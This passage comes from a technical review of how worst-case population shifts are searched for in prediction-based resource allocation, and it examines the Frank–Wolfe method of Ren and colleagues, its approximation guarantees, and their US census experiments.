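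They also agree if the number of units always equals the number of people in need. Every wasted unit then corresponds to one missed person, so regret is exactly half the number of errors at the cut-off. In real groups these two numbers are rarely equal, and when they are, a shift that makes need rarer or more common makes them differ.

A narrow uncertainty set can have the same effect. If the searches can change only the share of elderly patients, and both losses rise with that share, both searches will return the population with the largest share allowed.

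Even when the two worst populations differ, the accuracy search gives a valid upper bound on regret. Each unit of regret involves one person served without need and one person in need with an equal or lower prediction. Whatever threshold the evaluator uses, the model must misclassify at least one of them, so regret can't exceed the number of misclassified people. This bound is often too high to be useful. In a group of 40 with a worst-case error rate of 25%, it is ten people, but if the department has only five places, regret can't exceed five anyway.

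### Good allocations from poor estimates

If large errors can leave decisions intact, allocation policies may be safer than their accuracy suggests. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) gives the strongest argument for this view. In its setting, a planner can treat K out of M groups, such as schools or hospitals, and uses a randomised trial to estimate the average benefit in each. Estimating every benefit to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² observations. Finding an allocation whose value is within a fraction ε of the best achievable typically takes only about M/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, that is about 20 observations per group instead of 400.

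The method estimates each benefit only to within about √ε, then treats the K groups with the highest estimates. Groups far above or below the cut-off are still sorted correctly. Groups near it may swap places, but their benefits are similar, so each swap loses little value. The number of groups that could swap and the loss from each swap both grow in proportion to the estimation error, so the total loss grows with its square. If benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the groups get treatment and no estimate is off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 2.7% of the best achievable value. Doubling the error raises this limit to 10.7%.

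The result requires that no narrow range of benefits contains too many groups. The difficult case is when groups cluster around the cut-off, too close together for rough estimates to separate but far enough apart for the choice between them to matter. Even then, the loss can be small. If half the groups have a benefit of 0.48 and half 0.52, choosing at random loses about 4% on average. A planner can check the condition by counting how many of the rough estimates fall near the estimated cut-off.

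Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method on data from five trials, which covered class sizes, grants to very poor households, job training, acupuncture and a gargle for sore throats. They took the effects in each full dataset as the truth and simulated smaller samples from them. On average, the allocation missed its target for fewer than 5% of the possible budgets, and treating one more or one fewer group usually corrected the miss.

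This is good evidence that a planner can allocate well without precise estimates. It only partly addresses the worry about worst cases, because the population is fixed and the favourable 2.7% depends on its shape. A worst-case search can change that shape by moving weight to wherever swaps lose the most benefit. Casacuberta and Hardt also derive a cruder limit that holds for any mix. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, a swap loses at most 0.1 in benefit, so with a cut-off benefit of 0.5 the loss is at most 20%. The 20% limit is much weaker than 2.7%, but it holds under any reweighting that leaves the cut-off at 0.5 or above.

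The protection comes from a limit on every error, which the trial provides by sampling each group. A model that predicts individual outcomes from past records usually has no such limit. Its average error can be small even if its prediction for someone like person a is off by 0.9, and a worst-case search will look for populations in which such people compete with people in need.

The two papers also use different benchmarks. Casacuberta and Hardt compare an allocation with the best one based on true average benefits, whereas Ren and colleagues compare it with the best one in hindsight. Suppose two patients each have an independent 50% chance of needing the only bed, and the model predicts this correctly. Either choice is optimal based on average benefits, but the expected regret in hindsight is 0.25, because half the time exactly one patient needs the bed, and half of those times it goes to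 the other. A population can therefore be the worst for decisions in hindsight because its patients are hard to tell apart, even if no better model could be built from the same information.

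## How is the worst-case population found?

The search has two levels, like the uncertainty set. Because instance weights cannot be negative, Ren and colleagues can first find the highest expected decision loss, Vⱼ, for each instance j and then choose the weights.

### An easy outer problem and a hard inner one

The outer total, Σⱼ Q_ξ(j) × Vⱼ, is linear in the weights Q_ξ(j), and the chi-squared ball is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed weightings is also allowed. Therefore, a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

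Suppose five instances have worst-case losses of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the plain chi-squared radius is 0.25. The best weights move from 20% each to about 6%, 13%, 20%, 27% and 34%, and the average loss rises from 30% to 37%. At a larger radius, the same rule would give the instance with the lowest loss a negative weight. Staib and colleagues solve this case exactly by sorting the losses, computing the best weights for each possible number of instances with nonzero weight, and picking the best solution. This takes on the order of n log n steps for n instances.

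The inner problem, whose objective is a polynomial in the individual probabilities, is much harder. In the earlier three-person example, the expected regret is 2 × q_a × q_b. The regret is 0.5 for the population (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 0 for (0, 0, 1). The population halfway between them, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), has a regret of 0.125. A concave function would be at least 0.25 there, the average of the two ends. So the regret is not concave, and a method that always moves uphill may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

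This difficulty is severe for polynomials in general. *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization* (2013) notes that finding the maximum over all probability distributions is NP-hard even for quadratics, which correspond to groups of two. Good approximations exist if the degree is fixed. *A Unifying Framework for Quasi-Polynomial Optimization of Fixed-degree Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2026) also covers subsets of the probability distributions and general convex sets, but again for a fixed degree. Here the degree is the group size, so it grows with the problem. The hardness results are for arbitrary polynomials, and those that come from allocation problems might be easier, but nobody seems to have shown this either way.

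### Rewriting the objective

Ren and colleagues rewrite the inner problem in two steps so that its objective is DR-submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns in every direction. For a twice-differentiable function, this is the same as having no positive second derivatives.

1. **Subtract 1 from the loss.** If the loss is never above 1, as with relative regret, the new loss is never positive. The probabilities of all groups add up to 1, so every population's expected loss falls by exactly 1 and the worst population stays the same.
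2. **Optimise offsets.** Instead of choosing a person's probability qᵢ directly, the search chooses wᵢ = qᵢ − 1/n, the change from the observed value. All offsets are zero at the observed data.

The first step makes the second derivatives non-positive. A group's probability is a product such as q_a × q_a × q_b, and its first and second derivatives are never negative as long as the probabilities aren't negative. Each group's product is multiplied by its loss minus 1, which is zero or negative, so every second derivative is a sum of terms that are zero or negative. The second step only shifts the variables by a constant, so it doesn't affect the derivatives.

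In the three-person example, subtracting 1 from the loss of all nine ordered pairs turns the objective into

2·q_a·q_b − (q_a + q_b + q_c)²

On any real population the bracket equals 1, so this is the regret minus 1. *A refined error analysis for fixed-degree polynomial optimization over the simplex* (2013) uses the same device, multiplying lower-degree terms by powers of the sum to give all terms the same degree. The original regret's only non-zero second derivative was the one for a and b, at +2. Subtracting the squared bracket lowers every second derivative by 2, so the one for a and b becomes 0, all the others become −2, and the condition holds.

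This works for any loss with an upper limit of 1, not just allocation losses. It also leaves the shape of the problem unchanged. A DR-submodular function is concave along directions in which no variable decreases. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the search can't raise one without lowering another, and this concavity never applies. For example, along the line from (0, 0, 1) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), the new objective is as far from concave as the old one.

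Some losses need rescaling before they fit under the limit. Dividing regret by the number of units shrinks every loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change which population is worst. Ren and colleagues use the negative reciprocal for cross-entropy and a logarithm divided by a constant for squared error. These transformations are nonlinear, so the population with the highest average transformed loss may differ from the one with the highest average original loss.

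### The search step by step

The search adapts a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. At each iteration, the Frank–Wolfe method approximates the objective by a straight-line function, finds the allowed point where that function is highest, and moves part of the way there. Ren and colleagues based their version on an algorithm from Bian, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous DR-submodular Maximization*. For one instance of 40 people, it works like this:

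1. **Sample groups.** Draw 35,000 groups of 40 people from the current distribution. The first iteration uses the observed one.
2. **Compute the loss.** For each group, run the optimiser once on the predictions and once on the true outcomes, and compare the two allocations.
3. **Estimate the gradient.** Give each person a score that estimates how fast the expected loss would rise if their probability rose.
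4. **Apply momentum.** Add 0.7 times the new scores to 0.3 times the running scores from the previous iteration.
5. **Solve the linear step.** Find the distribution in the ball with the highest average score, using the routine of Staib and colleagues.
6. **Update.** Move the offsets by one fifteenth of the difference between that distribution and the observed one.

After 15 iterations, the search draws new groups from the final distribution to estimate the instance's Vⱼ. After doing this for every instance, it applies the linear step once more to weight the instances.

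The score in the third step needs only the losses and a count of who was in each group:

scoreᵢ = average over groups of (loss − 1) × (times person i appears) / qᵢ

The search can treat the allocation optimiser as a black box, because it changes only the chance of drawing each person, not the predictions for them, and the expected loss varies smoothly with that chance. Decision-focused learning often has to work out how a small change in a prediction alters the allocation, which is difficult because the allocation usually stays the same as predictions change and then jumps.

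Apart from a constant that is the same for everybody, the score equals the group size times the expected loss when one place in the group is reserved for person i. In the three-person example, the exact scores at the observed data are −4/3 for a, −4/3 for b and −2 for c. The expected regret for a group of two is 1/3 when one place is reserved for a or for b, and zero when it is reserved for c. With a radius of 0.125, the linear step returns (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), which is the true worst case. Because a and b stay tied, all later steps return the same answer, and so does the search.

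*Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation* (Ghosh and Lam, 2015) had already used this kind of search for simulations such as queues. Its gradient uses the same counts, divided by the same probabilities. Ren and colleagues' method can be seen as applying this approach to an allocation policy's loss and adding the second level across instances.

Momentum helps because the scores are noisy. When Staib and colleagues chose bands to suit a large population of music listeners, the plain Frank–Wolfe method performed poorly with noisy gradients, especially when each estimate used few samples. If the noise is independent between iterations, momentum with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 eventually reduces the noise by about a quarter.

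Two details matter when reimplementing the search. The first is the minus sign in front of the gradient in the published pseudocode. The routine of Staib and colleagues minimises, so the sign probably converts it into a maximiser. With a routine that already maximises, the sign would send the search towards the safest population. The second is the update. All 15 steps have the same size and start from the observed data, so the final distribution is the plain average of the 15 linear-step solutions, and an early step in a bad direction keeps its one-fifteenth share.

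### What the search costs

The search runs for 15 iterations with 35,000 groups each, or 525,000 allocation problems for one instance, one policy and one loss. Covering all 50 states takes about 26 million problems. The full study produced 75,000 worst-case distributions, which implies roughly 39 billion sampled problems.

The search time depends almost entirely on the optimiser. If the model predicts for each person separately, the evaluator can compute all the predictions once and look them up, so a top-k allocation only requires a sort. At ten microseconds per problem, a search over 50 states would take less than five minutes on one processor. If the allocation needs an integer programme that takes a tenth of a second, the same search would take a month on one processor, but the samples are independent, so many processors can share them.

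Whether 35,000 groups are enough depends on the noise in the scores. Ghosh and Lam prove that, for a group of n people and a loss between −1 and 1, the variance of a single-sample estimate is at most n(1 − qᵢ)/qᵢ. For 40 people, each with probability 1/40, this bound is 1,560. Averaging over 35,000 groups reduces the standard error to at most 0.21. A score is 40 times an expected loss, so this is an error of about half a percentage point in the expected loss of groups that contain person i.

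The noise grows as some people become rare, because the count is divided by a small probability. Ghosh and Lam therefore increase the number of samples as their search goes on, while Ren and colleagues keep it fixed. The equal steps offer some protection, because before the last step everyone still has a probability of at least 1/600, one fifteenth of their original probability. For someone at that minimum, the error is at most about two percentage points of expected loss.

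Subtracting 1 from the loss makes the scores noisier. If relative regret averages 20% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its typical size (root mean square) is 0.25, but the typical size of the loss minus 1 is 0.81. The scores are then roughly three times as noisy, and compensating would take about ten times as many samples. An evaluator can avoid this by subtracting the average loss instead of 1 when estimating the gradient, which reduces the typical size to 0.15. This doesn't affect the linear step, because subtracting a constant from every loss changes all the expected scores by the same amount.

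Larger groups require more sampling. The upper bound on the variance is about 100 times as high for groups of 400 people as for groups of 40, so the same precision takes up to 100 times as many groups, each ten times as large. A national programme would probably need smaller sampled groups or a different estimator.

### Does the 37% guarantee apply?

Ren and colleagues, citing Bian and colleagues, write that their kind of algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of 1/e, or about 37%. If this holds, the loss on the population that the search returns would be at least 37% of the highest loss in the uncertainty set, apart from a small error.

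Even if this were true, a 37% guarantee would add information only when the worst case is more than 2.7 times the loss on the observed data. In the three-person example at a radius of 0.125, the loss on the observed data, which requires no search, is already 64% of the worst case (0.222 out of 0.347).

The theorem also has conditions that the allocation problem doesn't meet. Bian and colleagues assume that the allowed set is down-closed, meaning that lowering any of an allowed point's variables towards zero gives another allowed point. Spending plans under a budget form such a set, since one can always spend less. *Non-monotone DR-submodular Maximization* (2019) calls this property crucial to the proofs for such algorithms, which use it to relate the algorithm's solution to the best one.

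Ren and colleagues introduced the offsets because the algorithm needs the zero vector to be an allowed point. But the set must also be down-closed, meaning that lowering a positive coordinate to zero gives another allowed point. The offsets don't satisfy this, because they must add up to zero for the probabilities to add up to 1. In the three-person example, the worst population has offsets of 1/12, 1/12 and −1/6. Lowering only the first to zero makes the probabilities add up to 11/12, so the result is not a population. The theorem also requires every variable to be at least zero, which rules out the negative offset. Going back to plain probabilities removes the negative values, but then the zero vector is no longer allowed.

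The problem would be trivial if the set were down-closed, meaning that the search could lower probabilities freely. The first derivatives of the rewritten objective are also never positive, so raising one probability while the others stay the same never increases the objective. With a down-closed set, the best solution would therefore be to remove everyone.

The second condition is that the objective must be non-negative throughout the box that surrounds the allowed set, including at points that aren't populations. The rewritten objective is negative almost everywhere. Adding the 1 back makes it equal to the regret on real populations, but not elsewhere. At q_a = q_b = q_c = 1, for example, it is 2 − 9 + 1 = −6. Bian and colleagues point out that adding a constant can make any such function non-negative, but the ratio then applies to the regret plus 6, which has a maximum of 6.347. Since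 37% of that is only 2.3, every population meets the guarantee, including those with no regret. For groups of 40, the constant would be on the order of 10⁶⁴.

Theorem 3.1 of Ren and colleagues shows that a solution with a given ratio on the rewritten problem has the same ratio on the original one. It doesn't guarantee any particular ratio on the rewritten problem, so that guarantee still has to come from Bian and colleagues.

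Bian and colleagues' algorithm restricts each linear step so that no variable can grow too fast, and their proof relies on this restriction. The pseudocode of Ren and colleagues does not include it.

Later work removes the first condition but not the second. Mualem and Feldman (2022), in *Resolving the Approximability of Offline and Online Non-monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, analyse an algorithm for general convex sets, including ones that are not down-closed. Its ratio is ¼(1 − m), where m is the smallest value that the largest variable can take, and they prove that no reasonably fast algorithm can do much better. For probabilities over 40 people, m is 1/40, so the ratio would be about 24%. The algorithm starts from the point where the largest variable is smallest, which here is the observed data, and then takes Frank–Wolfe steps much like those of Ren and colleagues. But it still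 requires the function to be non-negative wherever all the variables are between 0 and 1.

More recent results don't help either. *Bicriteria Submodular Maximization* (2025) shows that no algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio on sets that are not down-closed, even if it may violate the constraint to a limited extent. Aggarwal (2026), in *A (2√3-3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, raises the ratio to 0.464, but only for non-negative functions on down-closed sets.

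### A case where the search finds a tenth of the worst case

An example shows that the missing conditions matter. A clinic has one surgery slot and one physiotherapy slot a day, and two patients arrive, each eligible for only one of the slots. Its records contain 42 people. Two are surgery patients, one who needs the operation and one who doesn't but has the higher prediction. The other 40 are physiotherapy patients, and the 20 who don't need treatment have higher predictions than the 20 who do. The loss is 1 if the surgery slot goes to the wrong patient and 0.1 if the physiotherapy slot does.

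Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of the two surgery patients, and p₁ and p₂ the total probabilities of the two physiotherapy groups. A surgery patient and a physiotherapy patient never compete, so

expected loss = 2·s₁·s₂ + 0.2·p₁·p₂

In the observed data, the derivative is 2 × 1/42, or about 0.048, for each surgery patient and 0.2 × 20/42, or about 0.095, for each physiotherapy patient. The first linear step therefore adds weight to physiotherapy patients, because each of them competes with more patients. This makes surgery conflicts even rarer, so every later step also favors physiotherapy patients. The search ends with only physiotherapy patients and a loss of 0.05, although a population split evenly between the two surgery patients has a loss of 0.5.

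With exact gradients and a ball large enough to contain the worst-case population (a plain radius of at least 20), the search finds 10% of the worst-case loss, below both the 37% of Bian and colleagues and the 24% of Mualem and Feldman. The shortfall is smaller with a smaller ball. At a radius of 2, the surgery patients can make up at most about 35% of the population, which gives a loss of about 0.08, while the search still returns 0.05.

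The problem is that a surgery conflict takes two surgery patients, so adding a little weight to one achieves nothing if the other is almost never present. Real allocation problems can have the same structure when a serious failure depends on a rare combination of people and a minor failure is common.

Ghosh and Lam claim less for their version, proving that it converges to a point where the Frank–Wolfe gap is zero. The gap is the improvement that the next linear step appears to offer, so when it is zero, no small change appears to help. The final population in the clinic example also has a gap of zero. Ghosh and Lam therefore recommend running the search from several starting populations. If the clinic's search starts with surgery patients as a third of the population, those patients have the higher derivatives and the search finds the loss of 0.5. Ren and colleagues describe starting only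 from the observed data.

### The comparison with IPOPT

Because the search has no guarantee, it has to be judged by how well it works in practice. Ren and colleagues compared it with IPOPT, a general-purpose solver for smooth optimisation problems, on instances of eight people. Ignoring order, eight draws from eight people can produce only 6,435 groups, so the researchers could compute the loss of each one and give IPOPT the complete polynomial. With 40 draws from 40 people, there would be about 5 × 10²² groups.

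A plot shows the loss that the search found, as a share of IPOPT's value, against the number of groups sampled per iteration, up to 3,000. Each curve averages the results for one prediction task, one training method and one loss. All the curves rose with the number of groups sampled. By 3,000 groups, 87% of the curves had passed 80% of IPOPT's value, and all of them had passed 60%.

These results suggest that the search usually does much better than 37%. Bian and colleagues found the same on random quadratic problems that did meet their conditions, where their algorithm's ratio was always far above 1/e. But IPOPT is a local solver, so it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest, just as the Frank–Wolfe search can, and this weakens the evidence from the comparison. In the clinic example, both would probably report 0.05 if they started from the observed data, and the search would score 100%.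 Bian and colleagues instead used a solver that finds the global optimum, and the same could have been done here for at least the smallest allocation problems.

The plotted ratios also lack a baseline, which would be the observed data's own share of IPOPT's value. Reaching 80% would be a modest improvement if that share were already 64%, as in the three-person example, but a large one if it were 10%. And an average over states can hide individual policies for which the search did badly.

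It is also unclear how the results carry over to groups of 40. By Ghosh and Lam's limit, the standard error of the scores is at most 0.14 for eight people and 3,000 samples, and at most 0.21 for 40 people and 35,000 samples. The main experiments therefore used noisier scores than the test, despite almost twelve times as many samples. The polynomial also has degree 40 instead of 8, so it can have more false peaks.

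### Why the result is a lower bound

Every population the search produces lies inside the uncertainty set, because a mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as the loss on the population the search returns. If that population has a relative regret of 60%, the policy loses 60% of the achievable value under at least one allowed shift, and the evaluator can look at who is in the population.

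The evaluator needs to measure the loss under the worst-case distribution on fresh samples. The outer step gives the most weight to instances with high estimated losses, and some of those estimates are high by chance, so reusing them would overstate the loss. To evaluate each worst-case distribution, Ren and colleagues drew an instance 200 times and sampled 4,000 new groups from it each time.

A policy may be unsafe even if the search finds only a small loss. If the search finds a loss of 22%, the true worst case could be 22% or 90%. Comparisons between policies are uncertain for the same reason. If the search finds a loss of 30% for one policy and 40% for another, the first may be more robust, or the search may have missed the first policy's worst population. One check that takes little computation is to test each policy on the population found for the other, since both populations are allowed.

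More starting points and more iterations can only raise the lower bound, provided the evaluator keeps the best population found. Showing that a policy is robust requires an upper bound. The general Cauchy–Schwarz bound for groups can provide one when the radius is small, but it is far too loose at the radius that Ren and colleagues probably used. At that radius, the search can show that a policy is fragile but not that it is robust.

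## What did the search find on US census data?

Ren and colleagues presented their census experiments in July 2024 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. For each of 300 predictive models, they searched for the worst-case population under several losses, then scored each population on the other losses. The population that was worst for one loss was often far from the worst for another, though the size of the gap varied a lot.

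### Three simulated programmes

The data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) turned the survey into a set of prediction tasks for research on algorithmic fairness. Ren and colleagues used these data to predict whether a person is employed, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and how much they earn in dollars. In each task, an imaginary programme has limited help to give to people who are likely to be out of work or on a low income. Each of the 50 states is one instance, represented by 40 people.

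The researchers trained two models for every state and task. One minimised prediction error (cross-entropy for the yes-or-no tasks and squared error for income in dollars). The other minimised the regret-based loss of Elmachtoub and Grigas, with the knapsack problem as the decision. Training on this loss requires whole allocation problems instead of single records, so they drew 15,000 groups of 40 people from the training data. The employment models were logistic regressions, and the income models were neural networks with two hidden layers.

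The researchers examined 300 models, two for each combination of 50 states and three tasks. They searched for each model's worst case in all 50 states under five losses, which gives 300 × 50 × 5 = 75,000 worst-case populations.

Most of these searches therefore tested a model on people from a different state than the one it was trained on. This is already a distribution shift, and its effects are hard to predict. Ding and colleagues found that applying an income model to another state could raise or lower its accuracy, and could make its predictions more or less equal between racial groups.

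The definitions of need are crude. In the standard employment task, people aged 17 to 89 count as employed only if they are at work in a civilian job, so retired people, students, soldiers and workers on leave all count as not employed. If Ren and colleagues kept this label, a retired 75-year-old would count as needing the employment programme. The standard income task leaves out people who did not work in the past year, so a programme based on it would exclude many of the poorest. About 63% of the people who remain earn $50,000 or less. In a typical group of 40, about 25 people would be in need, and a programme with fewer than 25 places could choose at random and still pick someone in need about 63% of the time.

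### Losses for fairness and welfare

Besides top-k and knapsack regret, the study uses two other losses that depend on the allocation. The fairness loss starts from a top-k allocation and computes the true positive rate for each racial group, which is the share of people in need who receive help. It then measures how unequal these rates are with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For g groups with rates t₁ to t_g and an average rate t̄, the usual formula is

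Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |tᵢ − tⱼ| / (2 × g² × t̄)

The coefficient is 0 when all the rates are equal and 0.17 when the programme reaches 80% of the people in need in one group and 40% in another. It is also 0.17 when the rates are 20% and 10%, because it depends only on their relative sizes. So a policy can look equally fair while helping a quarter as many people.

Perfect predictions do not always bring the fairness loss to zero, so it is not a regret. If two people of different races need the only available place, one group's rate is 100% and the other's is 0%, whoever gets it. Some of the unfairness the search finds may come from scarcity rather than the model.

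The utility loss applies only to income in dollars. The programme distributes a fixed budget and tries to maximise Nash social welfare, which is the product of people's incomes. Maximising that product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the incomes, so a payment adds more to welfare the poorer the recipient is. Giving $1,000 to someone who earns $10,000 raises the logarithm of their income by 0.095, compared with 0.010 for someone who earns $100,000.

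### How to read the results

For each task and training method, the results form a five-by-five matrix. A row stands for the loss that the search maximised, and a column for the loss used to score the resulting population. Ren and colleagues divided each column by its diagonal entry, the score of the population found by searching for that very loss. This is the matrix for models trained with cross-entropy to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000:

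| Search maximised | Knapsack | Top-k | "Accuracy" | Fairness | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 100% | 91% | 29% | 65% | 4% |
| Top-k | 97% | 100% | 24% | 68% | 4% |
| "Accuracy" | 19% | 14% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Fairness | 82% | 78% | 32% | 100% | 5% |
| Cross-entropy | 92% | 85% | 24% | 93% | 100% |

In the top-k column, for example, the population found by the cross-entropy search has a top-k loss 85% as large as that of the population found by the top-k search.

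The strong diagonals that the paper highlights are partly built in, because each search maximises the loss that its own column measures and so should score highest in that column. They do provide a check on the algorithm. If a search targeting a different loss had found a clearly worse population for a given loss than the search targeting that loss, the targeted search would have failed. None of the 120 off-diagonal entries in the six matrices exceeds 100%, so no search failed in this way. Many of those entries are small, which is the evidence that the worst cases differ.

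Dividing by the diagonal also hides the size of the losses. An entry of 85% could mean a relative regret of 8.5% against a worst case of 10%, or 68% against 80%. The matrices also leave out the loss on the unshifted data.

The cross-entropy and squared-error columns need care because the search maximised transformed versions of these losses. The squared-error column uses a logarithm, so all its entries lie between 97% and 100%, which makes real differences look small. For example, if the worst population has an average squared error of 10¹⁰ (a typical error of $100,000), a population with an entry of 98% has an average squared error about 37% lower.

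### The 14% figure

In the main example Ren and colleagues take from this matrix, the population that was worst for accuracy had only 14% of the worst-case top-k loss, with a 95% confidence interval of less than one percentage point either way. An evaluator who relied on the accuracy search would have greatly underestimated how bad the allocations could get.

The "accuracy" entries are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them as misclassification rates. Suppose a model misclassifies nine of the 40 people in a state, which gives it close to the 77% accuracy that Ding and colleagues report for logistic regression on this task. At the radius the study probably used, the search could raise the misclassification rate from 22.5% to about 82%. According to the matrix, the worst population for cross-entropy has 24% of that worst-case rate, or about 20%. This would be slightly lower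 than the rate in the original data, even though cross-entropy is highest for people about whom the model is confidently wrong.

The 14% is also surprisingly low. At a threshold of 0.5, the model gives a higher prediction to everyone it wrongly classes as in need than to anyone it wrongly classes as not in need. If a population consists mostly of these two groups, nearly all the places go to people who don't need them, so the top-k loss should be close to its maximum.

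The numbers would fit better if these entries measured accuracy and the search had found the population on which the model was right most often. That population should have a low top-k loss. The worst population for cross-entropy would have 24% of the highest possible accuracy, so the model would be wrong about roughly three-quarters of the people in it. This explanation isn't perfect either, because a model that classifies everyone correctly has a top-k loss of zero, not 14% of the maximum. The researchers' public code should settle the matter, but until someone checks it, the 14% is weak evidence about accuracy-based searches.

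### What the other decision-blind searches missed

The searches for cross-entropy and squared error don't have this problem. This table shows how much of the worst-case top-k loss each search found:

| Task | Model trained on | Knapsack search | "Accuracy" search | Fairness search | Cross-entropy or squared-error search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Prediction error | 93% | 11% | 67% | 68% |
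| Income above $50,000 | Prediction error | 91% | 14% | 78% | 85% |
| Income in dollars | Prediction error | 79% | n/a | 53% | 64% |
| Employment | Regret | 77% | 33% | 9% | 10% |
| Income above $50,000 | Regret | 93% | 24% | 47% | 45% |
| Income in dollars | Regret | 77% | n/a | 52% | 51% |

For models trained on prediction error, the decision-blind searches in the last column found 64% to 85% of the worst-case top-k loss. This shortfall is substantial, but much smaller than one would expect from the 14% figure.

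The results on income in dollars support the paper's argument most clearly. For the models trained on squared error, the squared-error search found 55% of the worst-case knapsack loss, 31% of the worst-case utility loss and 30% of the worst-case fairness loss. These figures do not depend on how one interprets the accuracy results, and their confidence intervals extend at most 1.4 percentage points either way.

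The fairness results, which concern racial disparities, are less favourable to the argument. In the two yes-or-no tasks, the cross-entropy search, which ignores the allocation, found 85% to 98% of the worst-case fairness loss. The top-k search, which is designed for the allocation problem, found only 53% to 74%. For income in dollars, the top-k search did better, finding 42% to 43% compared with 22% to 30% for the squared-error search. So knowing whether a loss takes the allocation into account is not enough to predict how well a search using it will find the worst case for another loss.

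Because the top-k search may have missed the true worst case, the other searches may have found an even smaller share of it than the table shows.

The confidence intervals also look more precise than they are. Ren and colleagues computed them by treating the 50 models in each matrix as separate data points. But all 50 models were tested on the same 50 states, so the intervals show how much the results vary between models, but not how much they would change with a different 40 people from each state.

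### Changing the allocation rule

Ren and colleagues also warn that a policy tested under one allocation rule may be fragile under another, even if the change seems small. Comparing top-k with knapsack tests this, because the two rules use the same predictions and objective and differ only in what each person costs.

For the yes-or-no tasks, with models trained on prediction error, switching allocation rules made little difference. The top-k search found 95% to 97% of the worst-case knapsack loss, and the knapsack search found 91% to 93% of the worst-case top-k loss. For income in dollars, the top-k search found only 48% of the worst-case knapsack loss, while the knapsack search found 79% of the worst-case top-k loss. A model that is robust under one rule may therefore not be robust under the other, and how much of the loss a search misses can depend on which rule it used.

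Costs probably explain the asymmetry. A person with 16 years of education costs as much to serve as two people with eight years each. Serving that person by mistake can leave two people in need without help, whereas a mistake in the top-k problem displaces only one. The knapsack search can look for groups in which such mistakes are common, but the top-k search ignores costs.

The experiment may understate how much a change of rule can matter. It uses education as a stand-in for cost, and people with less schooling are also more likely to be out of work or on low pay, so the people who cost least to serve tend to be those predicted to need the most help. In a real programme, the people in greatest need may cost the most to serve, and the two worst cases could then differ more.

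### Who gets more weight

The paper also plots the weights that four searches gave to individual people in one instance. Before the searches, each of the 40 people had a probability of 0.025.

In the worst population for cross-entropy, a misclassified person's weight increases with the distance between their prediction and the decision boundary. The highest weights go to employed people whom the model confidently classed as unemployed, and to unemployed people whom it confidently classed as employed. These weights reach about 0.08, roughly three times the original probability.

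The fairness search concentrates on two kinds of people, both with a high predicted chance of being unemployed. Some are non-white and unemployed, so the model is right about them. The others are white and employed. The largest weights are about 0.15, so a person with that weight would appear about six times on average in a group of 40.

A small example shows why this combination is so unequal. Suppose the programme has ten places, and five unemployed non-white people and five employed white people have the highest predictions. Four unemployed white people have lower ones. The programme reaches all the unemployed non-white people and none of the unemployed white people, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5, the maximum for two groups. Without the five employed white people, all nine unemployed people would have received a place and the coefficient would have been zero. The employed white people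 cause the disparity, but the true positive rates do not include them because they are not in need.

In this instance, white people in need lose out. The Gini coefficient is the same whichever group is worse off, so other states could show the opposite. A single plot is therefore weak evidence of which group the models usually disadvantage.

When income is measured in dollars, the squared-error search gives people more weight the further their predicted income is from their true income. The utility search also gives more weight to people with large errors, but only if the error could affect who receives money. If someone earns $300,000 and has a predicted income of $150,000, the squared error is very large, but the programme would not give this person money under either figure. Someone who earns $80,000 and has a predicted income of $20,000 contributes less than a sixth as much squared error,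 yet may receive a payment that should have gone to someone earning $15,000. The worst population for utility combines many people on low incomes with a few better-off people whose predicted incomes are low. This helps explain why the squared-error search found only 31% of the worst-case utility loss.

### Models trained for the decision

Training on regret made the decision-blind searches less informative. The share of the worst-case top-k loss that the cross-entropy search found fell from 68% to 10% for employment and from 85% to 45% for income above $50,000. The squared-error search's share for income in dollars fell from 64% to 51%.

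The paper does not explain the drop, but the training method suggests a reason. A model trained on regret has to rank people well, but its scores need not be accurate probabilities. If it ranks people correctly but gives everyone a score above 0.5, the people with the highest cross-entropy are those who do not need help. A cross-entropy search fills the population with them, and the top-k loss falls to zero because nobody is left in need. Searching by cross-entropy is therefore a poor way to find the weaknesses of models trained on regret.

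The results also varied more between models trained on regret than between models trained on cross-entropy. In the employment task, the top-k search found 95% of the worst-case knapsack loss for cross-entropy models, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. For regret models it found 62%, plus or minus more than ten points. The result for one state's model may therefore be a poor guide to another's, even when both were trained the same way.

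These results don't show which kind of model is more robust, because the researchers divided each matrix by its own diagonal. A model with a worst-case relative regret of 20% and one with 80% would both show 100% on the diagonal.

### How far the results extend

The numbers depend on choices that a real programme would make differently. The paper does not report how many places the top-k problem had or how large the knapsack budget was, although regret depends heavily on how scarce the resource is. It also defines both problems for yes-or-no need, but does not explain how they work when the model predicts an income in dollars.

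The $50,000 threshold may matter too. Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold in an older census dataset and found that accuracy and the gaps between racial groups changed substantially. With a threshold closer to the poverty line, the share in need would fall well below 63%, and the worst populations could be quite different.

Forty people is also a very small sample to represent a state, especially for the fairness loss. A racial group that makes up 2% of a state's population has a 45% chance of being absent from a random sample of 40. If only one member of a group in the sample is in need, the group's true positive rate there can only be 0% or 100%. Ding and colleagues warn that some states' data include very few people from certain ethnic groups, and that conclusions drawn from them may be highly inaccurate. They intended the datasets for comparing algorithms and advise against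 relying on them alone to study inequality. The census experiments are likewise best read as evidence about how different searches behave, rather than about which of a state's residents an actual programme would fail.

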